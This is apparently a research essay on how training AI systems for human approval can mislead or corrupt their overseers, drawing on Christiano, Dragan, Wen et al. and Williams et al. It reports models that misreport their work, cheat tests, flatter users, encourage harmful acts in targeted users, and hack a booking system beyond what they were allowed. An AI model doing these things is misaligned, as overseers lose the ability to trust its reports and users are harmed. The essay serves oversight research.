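Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They focus on hidden influence because a person who notices an attempt to influence him can take it into account and resist it if he wants to. The usual objection is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative even though everyone can see them. The three reply that open pressure is not manipulation. They call it coercion if the person can't resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if he can resist but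 gives in.

This reply may be right about the word "manipulation", but it doesn't help an overseer. If open nagging raises his ratings, the AI learns from the higher ratings whether or not the nagging counts as manipulation. Hidden influence can also improve a decision. In an example from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, a man plans to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees that he should drink less. His friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, without telling him why, and he decides not to drink. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count this as manipulation even though he decides better by his own standards. Whether an influence is hidden therefore doesn't determine whether it corrupts the person.

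It is also unclear what has to be hidden from the overseer. He can read every word of a sound argument, but he may not know that the AI chose it from a thousand true ones because it predicted this one would move him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar problem when he asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer that it need not, because people can rely on reasonable assumptions about why the warnings are there. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print them, those assumptions would be false and the influence would be hidden.

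An overseer assumes that an AI explains its work in a certain way because the explanation is accurate. If training favoured that kind of explanation because it earned high ratings, the overseer is wrong, even though nobody concealed anything. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not call this manipulation, because their definition requires someone to hide the influence intentionally.

### Truth and the person's own verdict

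An influence tracks the truth if it would have worked differently had the conclusion been false. Flattery doesn't, because an AI could give an overseer the same compliment when proposing a bad plan. Moti Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, though it need not bypass anyone's rationality. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one.

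Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, shows what tracking is worth to an overseer. Let X be a claim, and let C be the event that a certain source convinces him of X. Then

P(X | C) / P(not X | C) = [P(X) / P(not X)] × [P(C | X) / P(C | not X)]

The left side gives the odds that X is true once the source has convinced the overseer of it. The last factor is how many times more likely the source is to convince him when X is true than when it is false. Suppose he starts with even odds. If the source would convince him 90% of the time when X is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the odds become nine to one. If it would convince him 90% of the time either way, the last factor is 1, so the odds stay even and he has learned only that the source is persuasive.

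This is why the verdict on the sound argument about fish depends on the source. If the AI could have argued just as convincingly that fish feel nothing, the overseer has reached a true conclusion by luck, and the same AI may mislead him next time. The argument still gives him good reasons if he can judge its steps himself. The less he can judge them, the more he has to rely on how reliably the source argues for what is true.

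Of the four criteria, only truth-tracking clearly classifies both the flattery and the false argument as corrupting. But the overseer can't apply it to the false argument himself, because he believes the conclusion. Testers could estimate a source's reliability on questions with known answers, but unfamiliar moral questions have no known answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks which reasons an influence should help people track, since moral reasons can conflict with prudential ones. Anyone who denies that there are moral facts needs some other criterion for changes in basic values.

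The fourth criterion is whether the overseer himself would approve of the influence if he understood how it worked. Most overseers would want to withdraw the extra marks if they learned that a compliment had produced them, but most would stand by their new view of fish. For the false argument, the answer depends on what counts as understanding. The overseer could know every stage of his own thinking and still not notice that one step was invalid. If understanding includes noticing the mistake, he would reject the argument, but the criterion would then depend on truth as well as on his own judgment.

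A test based on the person's own approval also has to specify when the person is asked. Someone who has joined a cult will usually approve of how he joined, even if he would have objected beforehand. Letting his earlier self decide would allow him to protect himself from the cult, but it would also allow a slaveholder to refuse to hear the argument that would have shown him that slavery was wrong. If the later self decides, both the slaveholder's and the cult member's changes of mind count as persuasion.

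Shlomo Cohen holds that manipulation has no sharp boundary and that cases resemble clear examples of it to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can leave the definition open and ask which feature of an influence causes concern. That advice suits oversight, because hidden influence needs different safeguards from influence that doesn't track the truth. The lack of an agreed definition also supports Dai's claim that defence is harder to train than attack.

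### Christiano's test for an unreasonably compelling argument

Christiano considered false but convincing arguments in his 2016 work on security amplification. He imagined an agent whose beliefs become more accurate when it hears arguments from humans, and asked what would happen when it heard arguments from more powerful intelligences. Some of those arguments might be unreasonably compelling, convincing people without giving them good reason. In the extreme, such arguments could persuade someone of almost any position.

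In Christiano's test, a man is reliably told that he will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly, knowing where it came from, and end up believing X. Christiano thought the man should then accept X straight away, without waiting for the argument, but only because the forecast includes a correct evaluation. A man who learns that a weekend with a cult will convince him that its leader is divine has no reason to believe it beforehand. By Christiano's test, an evaluation seems incorrect if a person who fully understood it would not think that the argument should have persuaded him.

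This is the fourth criterion, applied to arguments. Since nobody fully understands their own thinking, Christiano suggested an approximation in which people who have been convinced by an argument look at an outline of how they evaluated it, with entries such as "I concluded that x followed from a and b", and ask whether they were right to be convinced. He hoped that people could evaluate arguments in small, abstract steps of this kind.

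The person can then review the review in the same way. Let V₀ be his verdict on the argument, and let R be the operation of reviewing an outline of how he reached a verdict. His later verdicts are

V₁ = R(outline of V₀), V₂ = R(outline of V₁), and so on.

An ordinary trick should fail somewhere in this series of reviews. For example, the flattered overseer may be pleased with his rating until he reads in the outline that he raised it just after the compliment. But an attacker might construct an argument that the person would endorse at every review. Christiano called this a kind of fixed point, the mathematical term for something that an operation leaves unchanged. Here, each further review leaves the person convinced. Christiano accepted that a real fixed point of this kind would limit security amplification, because no number of amplification rounds could make finding an attack harder than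 finding the fixed point.

Christiano doubted, though, that an argument that survived every level of review would be flawed. A plainly wrong argument could conceivably survive, but he found it very hard to construct a plausible example. Survival suggested to him quite strongly that the argument was "convincing for endorsed reasons". If a person would never object to an argument however carefully they reviewed their own reasoning, it is hard to say on what basis anyone else could call it unreasonable for them. Christiano concluded only that such fixed points were not obviously a problem. He thought it much more likely that people would be unable to evaluate arguments in this abstract way and would have to judge them directly.

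After ten reds in a row at roulette, a gambler concludes that black is more likely next because he thinks the colours have to even out. He reads an outline of this reasoning and approves it. He then reviews his approval and approves that too, because he applies the same false belief about chance each time. Repeated review by one person can therefore add very little, since he may bring the same blind spot to each review.

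Christiano could reply, correctly, that the gambler does not fully understand his own evaluation and that a lesson in probability would change his mind. But then whether an argument is a fixed point depends on what the reviewer knows. An overseer judging an AI's argument on an unfamiliar subject may be in the gambler's position, with nobody available who knows enough to correct him.

Fixed points for contradictory conclusions would be harder to defend. Suppose an AI could convince the overseer, equally thoroughly and at every level of review, either that deleting an identical mind is harmless or that it is murder. He would endorse whichever argument he happened to read, but both conclusions can't be right. Even someone who denies that there are moral facts could object that the AI's choice of argument, rather than the overseer's values, had settled the question. Nobody knows whether such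 pairs of arguments exist. If careful reviewers tended to reach the same conclusion whichever side's argument they read, Christiano's doubt would be much better supported.

### What makes an overseer's case different

People have long tried to influence their judges. Students flatter examiners, and lawyers choose arguments that will move a jury. The four criteria apply to these cases too, so they don't explain why an AI's influence on its overseer should be especially worrying.

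One difference is the number of attempts. A lawyer presents a case to a jury once, perhaps after a few rehearsals, whereas a training process can try a vast number of outputs and reinforce whatever scores well. The more outputs it tries, the more likely it is to find a misleading one. An overseer who has never fallen for a salesman's pitch has resisted people who had only a few attempts each, which doesn't show that he can resist outputs selected from so many.

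The search also affects the overseer who measures its success. If a salesman talks someone into buying a bad car, the car still breaks down, and the buyer learns that he made a mistake. A corrupted overseer may never get such evidence, because his approval is what counts as a good result. If he has come to believe that deleting identical minds is harmless, he will give high ratings to an AI that deletes them, and he will see those ratings as evidence that the AI is working well.

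Copying an overseer also removes the protection that comes from consulting different people. A jury has twelve members partly because an argument that fools one of them may not fool the others. Amplification may use thousands of copies of the same overseer or assistant, and an input that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the rest if they receive it under the same conditions, so a vote among them adds little. Any system trained to imitate the overseer would have the same weakness.

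An overseer can also be corrupted without anyone intending it. On Mills's account, a manipulator knows that the reasons he offers are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out website designs and keeps those that increase purchases or time spent on the site. It could end up with designs that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates people in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence exerted without concern for whether it reveals reasons to the person, which might cover the algorithm without attributing a plan to it. Another option is to blame designers who took too little care.

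A developer trying to protect an overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the overseer's ratings are distorted whether or not the distortion was intended. But unintended distortion is harder to detect. A developer who searches an AI's reasoning for plans to deceive may find none, even if training has favoured misleading outputs.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's agreement with British policy proposals 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, an AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people's attitudes had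 fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results do not show whether an AI can corrupt someone's values. A person may support a policy more strongly because he has learned something about its effects, or give to a charity because he now thinks his money will do more good there. In both cases his values could be unchanged. The large drop in the effect also gives little sign of a deep and lasting change, although a temporary shift could distort an overseer's ratings if he gave them soon after the conversation.

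The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that pressed a software maintainer to approve its code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. The institute warned that it had seen only a few such events, under very specific conditions. One refusal is weak evidence of how often reviewers would resist. Approval would not have shown that the maintainer's values had been corrupted either, since a maintainer can accept bad code through haste or a false belief about what it does.

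## How optimising for approval finds misleading inputs

A training process that keeps whatever the overseer rates highly also keeps outputs that he rates highly by mistake.

### What the highest rating selects

Write the overseer's rating of an output x as

A(x) = Q(x) + D(x)

The overseer's rating of an output, A(x), is the sum of Q(x) and D(x). Q(x) is the output's true quality, the rating he would give if he understood it fully and made no mistakes. D(x) is his error, which is positive when he rates the output too highly. Even if his errors average zero over all outputs, they will not average zero among the outputs selected for high ratings. The output with the highest A out of many probably has both a high Q and a high D, because each raises A.

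Suppose that quality and error vary independently from one output to the next, and that each follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_D. Then, among outputs with rating a,

average D = a × σ_D² / (σ_Q² + σ_D²)

If quality and the overseer's rating error have equal standard deviations, then on average half of the amount by which a rating exceeds the mean is error. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 point, and a system writes a thousand outputs and submits the one with the highest rating. On average, that rating will be about 4.6 points above the mean, of which 2.3 are quality and 2.3 are error. The overseer overrates the output, but it is still 2.3 points better than a random one. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2 points instead, the highest rating rises to about 7.2 points above the mean, of which only 1.4 are quality.

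In this example, selecting for approval helps even when the overseer is careless. The danger comes from errors that are rare but very large, which a bell curve makes almost impossible and a real overseer may not. Suppose that one output in a billion is harmful but wins his full approval, and that no other output does. The probability of meeting at least one such output in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ

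The chance that the harmful output turns up is about one in a million for a thousand draws and about 63% for a billion. Whenever it turns up, the system selects it because it has the highest rating. An auditor who read a thousand random outputs would almost certainly find nothing wrong with the overseer's ratings. The auditor's report would be accurate about ordinary outputs but nearly useless for predicting the output selected from a billion draws.

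The figure of one in a billion is invented, and nobody has measured the real frequency for any overseer. If it were one in 10³⁰, even a billion draws would almost never find a misleading output. The risk depends on how common misleading outputs are and how hard the system searches. Developers have an incentive to search harder because doing so usually also finds better outputs.

### Why training can need far fewer attempts

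Reinforcement learning does not draw blindly. After each batch of ratings, it changes the model so that highly rated outputs become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In its simplest form, the change follows the direction

average of A(x) ∇ log π(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the model produces x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and the average runs over outputs that the model itself produces. Because A is the sum of Q and D, this direction is also a sum, with one part that raises quality and another that raises the overseer's error. The learning algorithm receives only the total.

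Suppose the harmful output has nine features, such as a confident tone, a compliment and an invented statistic. If each appears by chance in one output in ten, independently of the others, all nine appear together in one output in a billion. But if each feature raises the rating on its own, training can make them more common one at a time. Even if it takes a thousand ratings to detect each feature's advantage, training needs only nine thousand ratings, compared with roughly a billion for blind search.

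This calculation assumes that the model already produces each feature occasionally, since an output that never appears contributes nothing to the average. It also assumes that each feature raises the rating enough to stand out from the noise, even when some of the others are missing, and that the model can learn the feature and repeat it in new outputs.

A little flattery often pleases people a little, so flattery probably meets these conditions, and training can find it much more easily than blind search could. A threat may not meet them, because a half-convincing threat would annoy the overseer and lower the rating. If only the complete combination of features earns approval, training has no gradient to follow and needs about as many draws as blind search.

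### Searching without any wish to mislead

Neither calculation depends on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI sincerely tries to find the city plan its overseer would like best. It considers a billion plans, predicts his rating of each and shows him the one with the highest predicted rating. In doing so, it searches for large values of D as well as Q, though an AI that wanted to trick him into approving a bad plan might aim at different plans. A search like this is how the helpful AI in Dai's 2018 warning could come to look for adversarial examples to its users' values.

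The sincere AI could avoid the problem if it could tell Q from D, and it may have much of the knowledge it needs to do so. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind said she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not know that people care about a house of cards in it. Language models do have such knowledge. Her newer worry was that developers have no reliable way to extract it and make it the target of training. They train on feedback instead, so the model optimises for approval even where it could predict that people would object.

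In one of her examples, a user asks a model for a reservation at a restaurant with no free tables. The model breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs-up. In a second version, the model never tells the user that the restaurant is full and persuades them to want to eat elsewhere, and the user again gives a thumbs-up.

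Dragan also gave a reason to think innocent errors are less dangerous, which is that a model that really believed people wanted what it was doing would have no reason to hide it, so people would have plenty of chances to correct it. This is persuasive for errors that people can see once they look. It is less persuasive for outputs that selection has favoured because the overseer looked and saw nothing wrong, since the overseer can keep missing those errors even when the model conceals nothing.

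### Weak points that models inherit

Christiano argued in 2016 that an AI that imitates a person inherits that person's weaknesses. If some input makes the person behave badly, then bad behaviour is the correct prediction, and a better imitator will reproduce it more faithfully.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separated three quantities involved in training on ratings. The first is what developers want, such as a correct answer. The second is the judgement of a person with limited time, who may miss subtle errors and too readily accept assertive, flattering or long answers. The third is the output of a reward model trained to predict such judgements. If rhetoric sways people, the reward model will tend to score it highly, and a language model trained to score well on the reward model will produce more of it, which will then sway people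 too.

Raters can correct only the mistakes they don't share with the reward model. In Dragan's hypothetical example, a model learns to put emojis everywhere because a few emojis coincided with good ratings. People would soon notice the overuse.

Reward models learn some human weaknesses more easily than others. The more general of the two reward models that Wen and colleagues trained learned from 38,716 comparisons. A flaw that appears once in a billion outputs would almost certainly be missing from that data, so the model could copy it only by luck or because it follows from a broader habit that the data do contain. Broad habits, such as trusting an answer that cites statistics, are easier for the model to learn, and training can exploit them step by step. Once a reward model has learned them, a developer can query it millions of times, whereas a person faced with a million attempts would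 get tired or complain that something was odd.

Dai and Christiano discussed whether designers could keep reinforcement learning from exploiting such flaws in an overseer. Christiano mentioned methods that keep the trained system close to an imitation of a human. One is quantilising, in which the system takes outputs from a trusted source and picks at random among, say, the best-rated 1%. This makes any output at most a hundred times more likely, so the probability of a harmful output could rise from one in a billion to at most one in ten million. However, the system gives up most of the benefit of searching for something much better than the source usually produces.

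Christiano thought such methods tricky but possibly helpful. He was more concerned that designers would have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway. Searching over many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good algorithm, and he expected a system that could not use it to fall behind its competitors. Amplification also optimises, because it builds on the optimising that individual people do when they think.

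Dai answered that a search run by the overseer is probably safer than the search inside reinforcement learning. An overseer knows the situation, so he can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid generating ones that might trigger a flaw in his own evaluation. Dai called the training algorithm "dumb", and its designer has to set any safety limits in advance and apply them to every case. Dai's distinction is sound but limited, because an overseer can avoid triggering a flaw only if he has some idea where it is. Christiano placed most of his hope in security amplification, but he had acknowledged that it would remove only weaknesses that came from the human, not those that the learning process introduces.

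### An experiment with human evaluators, and its faults

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on approval makes a model better at misleading people. They used two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning.

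The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
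|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three conditions. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

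*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious faults in this experiment. They found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. In the re-run, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

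Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three conditions, which used the questions and a general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking, in which the reward rises while true performance falls. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators are also short of time. Chandna and colleagues pointed out that the paper had not mentioned this.

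Their criticism fits the equation for approval. If a model cannot see the passage, it has almost no way to raise Q, so training can improve its score only through D. Restoring the passage lets the model find correct answers, which training can then reward. The original results on questions are therefore good evidence about training in which neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth, but poor evidence about ordinary training.

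Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they did not show that the corrected model misleads people less. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, although they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The programming result is harder to dismiss. Wen and colleagues noticed that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to pass such tests, and people accepted more of its faulty programs. The cut descriptions may have inflated the effect, but real reviewers also stop checking at some point, and a reward based only on what they check does not train a model to be correct on the rest.

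### Training on users' reactions

Paid evaluators usually tell the model nothing about themselves, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users, because repeatedly deploying such a system on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

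The researchers started with a model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost every setting. They let it talk to the simulated users, trained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the method explored only by random sampling. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or be violent, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, a claim they could not check. One would expect this speed if each small step towards the harmful behaviour earned slightly better ratings.

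Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the harm.

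Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the model trained this way stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter did not recognise this tactic, which also earned good ratings.

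When Williams and colleagues asked the trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This written reasoning is weak evidence of the model's intentions, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Because the users were simulated, these results are limited evidence about people. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that determined how the users gave ratings. They admitted that one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful actions they took and rated the conversation higher afterwards, was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training will find and target exploitable ratings if they exist, but it cannot be used to estimate how many real users give them.

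A few months later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

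The new model had looked good in tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable results from users. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

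The equation also applies to the user trial, which measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in training. If agreeable answers earn undeserved approval, they raise scores in both the trial and training, so a good trial result could not rule out the problem. The testers' unease was useful because it came from a different kind of judgement. OpenAI's account is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

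### Errors concentrated where reviewers miss them

The same selection could affect research that AI systems carry out for human reviewers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. It argues that even if the agents are not secretly sabotaging the work, people could end up with a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

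Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model tells us about another. If developers train agents on human ratings of such tasks, the agents learn to produce work that looks correct to reviewers. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and penalise, but it doesn't remove the ones they miss and may even reward some of them. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

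Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 90. If training eliminates exactly those 90, reviewers catch none of the 10 that remain. The number of undetected errors is the same as before, but reviewers have lost a warning. Before training, they could infer from the 90 errors they caught that the agent was unreliable and that more errors probably remained. Now they see a clean record. The number of undetected errors would rise only if training also produced new ones, for example by replacing a visible gap in the evidence with a smooth but mistaken argument. Bowkis and colleagues think continued optimisation could make errors harder and harder to spot, but they support this with a conceptual argument, not an experiment.

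They grant that human researchers also make mistakes and work for approval, though to a lesser extent. They also expect AI research to be harder to check because agents may make mistakes unlike those people make, which reviewers have not learned to look for, and can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. In many fields, later experiments would expose the errors, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

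This worry has some support from current models, which sometimes produce work that looks finished when it isn't. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the figures don't show whether training has already pushed errors into places where nobody looks. The argument is also weaker for tasks with an independent check, such as writing a proof that a computer can verify, because the reward doesn't depend on a reviewer's impression.

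### A mistaken overseer and a changed one

So far D has covered everything that separates the overseer's rating from true quality. It can hide two different failures. Let Q₀(x) be the true quality of an output by the values the overseer held before he saw it, and Q₁(x) its true quality by the values he holds afterwards. Then

A(x) = Q₀(x) + [Q₁(x) − Q₀(x)] + [A(x) − Q₁(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of a change in the overseer's values, and the second is his mistake in applying the values he now has. A search for high ratings will favour outputs that increase either bracket. We cannot tell from the equation whether a change of values was corrupting, since a sound argument about fish can change an overseer's values too.

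An evaluator who accepts a faulty program is mistaken, but his goal has not changed. He still wants correct programs, and he would withdraw his approval if someone showed him the failed test. The study by Wen and colleagues is evidence only of this kind of failure. OpenAI's episode is less clear, because users who gave agreeable answers a thumbs-up may have believed the flattery or may only have enjoyed it. OpenAI reported no measurements of whether the model changed what its users cared about.

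The simulated users come closest to the other failure, the corruption of a person's values. Talking someone out of a trip changes what they want to do, as in Dragan's story of the full restaurant. But a user who stays at home because of exaggerated weather warnings still has the same reasons for travelling and has been misled about the trip. A language model playing a traveller also has no long-held values to corrupt. None of these studies shows that training on approval has changed a real person's values.

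These studies were also poorly suited to detecting lasting changes in how evaluators judge. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators rated each output once and never judged the same problem twice. The simulated conversations in the study by Williams and colleagues lasted only one or two turns. Training of this kind does not reward an output for changing how someone will judge next month, because later ratings do not count towards that output's reward. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attributed this to the weakness of their method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer horizons improve.

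## Dividing questions into pieces too small to carry an attack

One way to protect an approval signal is to ask several overseers instead of one. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge one case in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same case, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³, with p = 0.001

or about three in a million. This depends on the mistakes being independent. Copies of one person share his weaknesses, so an argument that fools him would win a unanimous vote. Voting can even make matters worse. On a question that misleads each reviewer 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

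Christiano therefore treated chance failures and attacks as separate problems. Reliability amplification combines agents that occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. Security amplification makes it harder to find an input on which the group fails. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Other copies of him could outvote that copy, but voting would not protect them from a clever argument for sabotaging their work, because it would persuade them too.

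### Failures that a vote can correct

Amplification needs a way to correct chance failures because it uses so many copies. If ten copies work on a question, each fails 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils the answer, then the answer will be bad almost 10% of the time. Combining such groups into larger groups soon makes failure nearly certain.

Christiano's remedy was to have three agents discuss the problem, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Two bad agents would defeat this, but that should be rare. With one bad agent, the outcome depends on whether the two good ones can recognise a good proposal. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks an answer at random. If the agents can't tell the bad answer from the good ones, the group will still choose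 it 1% of the time, however many agents vote.

The agents also have to be about equally able. A bad agent much cleverer than the others could make its proposal look best, or tip the vote towards a proposal with a flaw the others had missed. On a task with many steps, the agents need a plan they all understand, because a group that follows one member's private plan depends on that member at every later step.

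### Making each piece simpler than the simplest attack

More votes do not help against an attack, so Christiano proposed changing what each copy sees. Suppose we could measure the complexity of a question, and let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one overseer. A group of copies keeps splitting a question into simpler ones until every piece has complexity below k_A. By definition no such piece is an attack, so every copy keeps cooperating. An adversary has to find an input that does damage despite the splitting, and Christiano hoped that any such input would have complexity above k_A. Copies of a model distilled from this group would form the next group, and each round would make the simplest attack more complex, until nobody could find one.

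His provisional measure of complexity was

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a particular random process produces the question Q. Christiano considered all the ways he might pick a question at random without meaning any harm. He might type random characters, ask about something in his own life, or flip coins to work his way down a hierarchy of topics. The process chooses one of these methods at random and uses it. With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. Familiar questions are simple, and questions that someone would have to search for are complex. A search through a billion random questions can be expected to reach a complexity of about 30 bits.

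One method matters more than the others, and Christiano supposed that the process uses it half of the time. The process draws a random question, considers the subquestions that would come up in answering it, and outputs one of them at random. If every question has N subquestions, and Q′ is a subquestion of Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

The 2 is there because the process uses this method half the time, and the N because it picks one subquestion out of N. Q′ is certain to be simpler than Q₁ if Q₁ accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. In other words, someone who saw only the subquestion should have less than a 1/(2N) chance of guessing which question it came from. With 16 subquestions this limit is 1/32, and log₂ 32 = 5, so each subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about the original.

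For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come up in answering "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If 64 equally likely questions lead to this subquestion, and each has 16 subquestions, then it is at least 64/32 = 2 times as probable as any one of the 64, and so at least one bit simpler. If only one question leads to it, then under the formula it could be up to five bits more complex than that question, and splitting may have achieved nothing.

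Christiano wrote that this could not be the right definition and that he expected someone to find a better one. He also wrote that security amplification could not directly protect overseers from the AI they are training. To distil the group, someone has to rate the new model's outputs, which could contain attacks. Rating them well requires informed oversight, so the scheme needs a separate solution to the informed oversight problem before it can run for more than a round or two with reasonable resources.

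### How many questions are safe

Whether the scheme can start depends on k_A. Christiano asked how many random questions it would take, on average, to find an attack on a thoughtful AI researcher who knew about the danger. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

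The lower figure is small enough to test. Christiano estimated that a person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would produce two million. He suspected that people who looked for dangerous questions would find them between 10 and 1,000 times as often as random drawing would. If so, ten people would find as many in a year as someone who drew between 20 million and two billion questions at random. He would have been surprised if such a search had found an attack on a careful overseer. If it did, he thought it would probably be possible to strengthen the overseer against it.

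A test like this also depends on noticing when an attack has worked. Everyone would notice if a question made a volunteer try to wreck the project, but if it changed his values, he might report that nothing had gone wrong. Testers could look for such changes by asking him the same moral questions before and after, though they would then have to decide which changes counted as damage.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders's essay on Christiano's programme, converts the two figures into amounts of material a person might see.

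| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

Saunders's figures for English text imply only about 2.6 bits per word, which is low for English, so the real word limits are probably lower. In any case, an essay arguing for a new moral view would not fit. A compliment or a threat might fit easily, so designers could not rely on shortness alone. They would also have to check the permitted inputs, which is practical for 10⁸ inputs but hopeless for 10³⁰.

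The gap between the two figures also shows why the scheme needs distillation. 10³⁰ is about 100 bits and 10⁸ is about 27, so if each split made a question one bit simpler, a group would need 73 levels of splitting to get from one to the other. With 16 pieces per split, that makes about 10⁸⁸ pieces. No group could answer so many, but a model trained to imitate the first few levels could replace those levels, and the next group could start from that model.

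### How meta-execution hides the whole question

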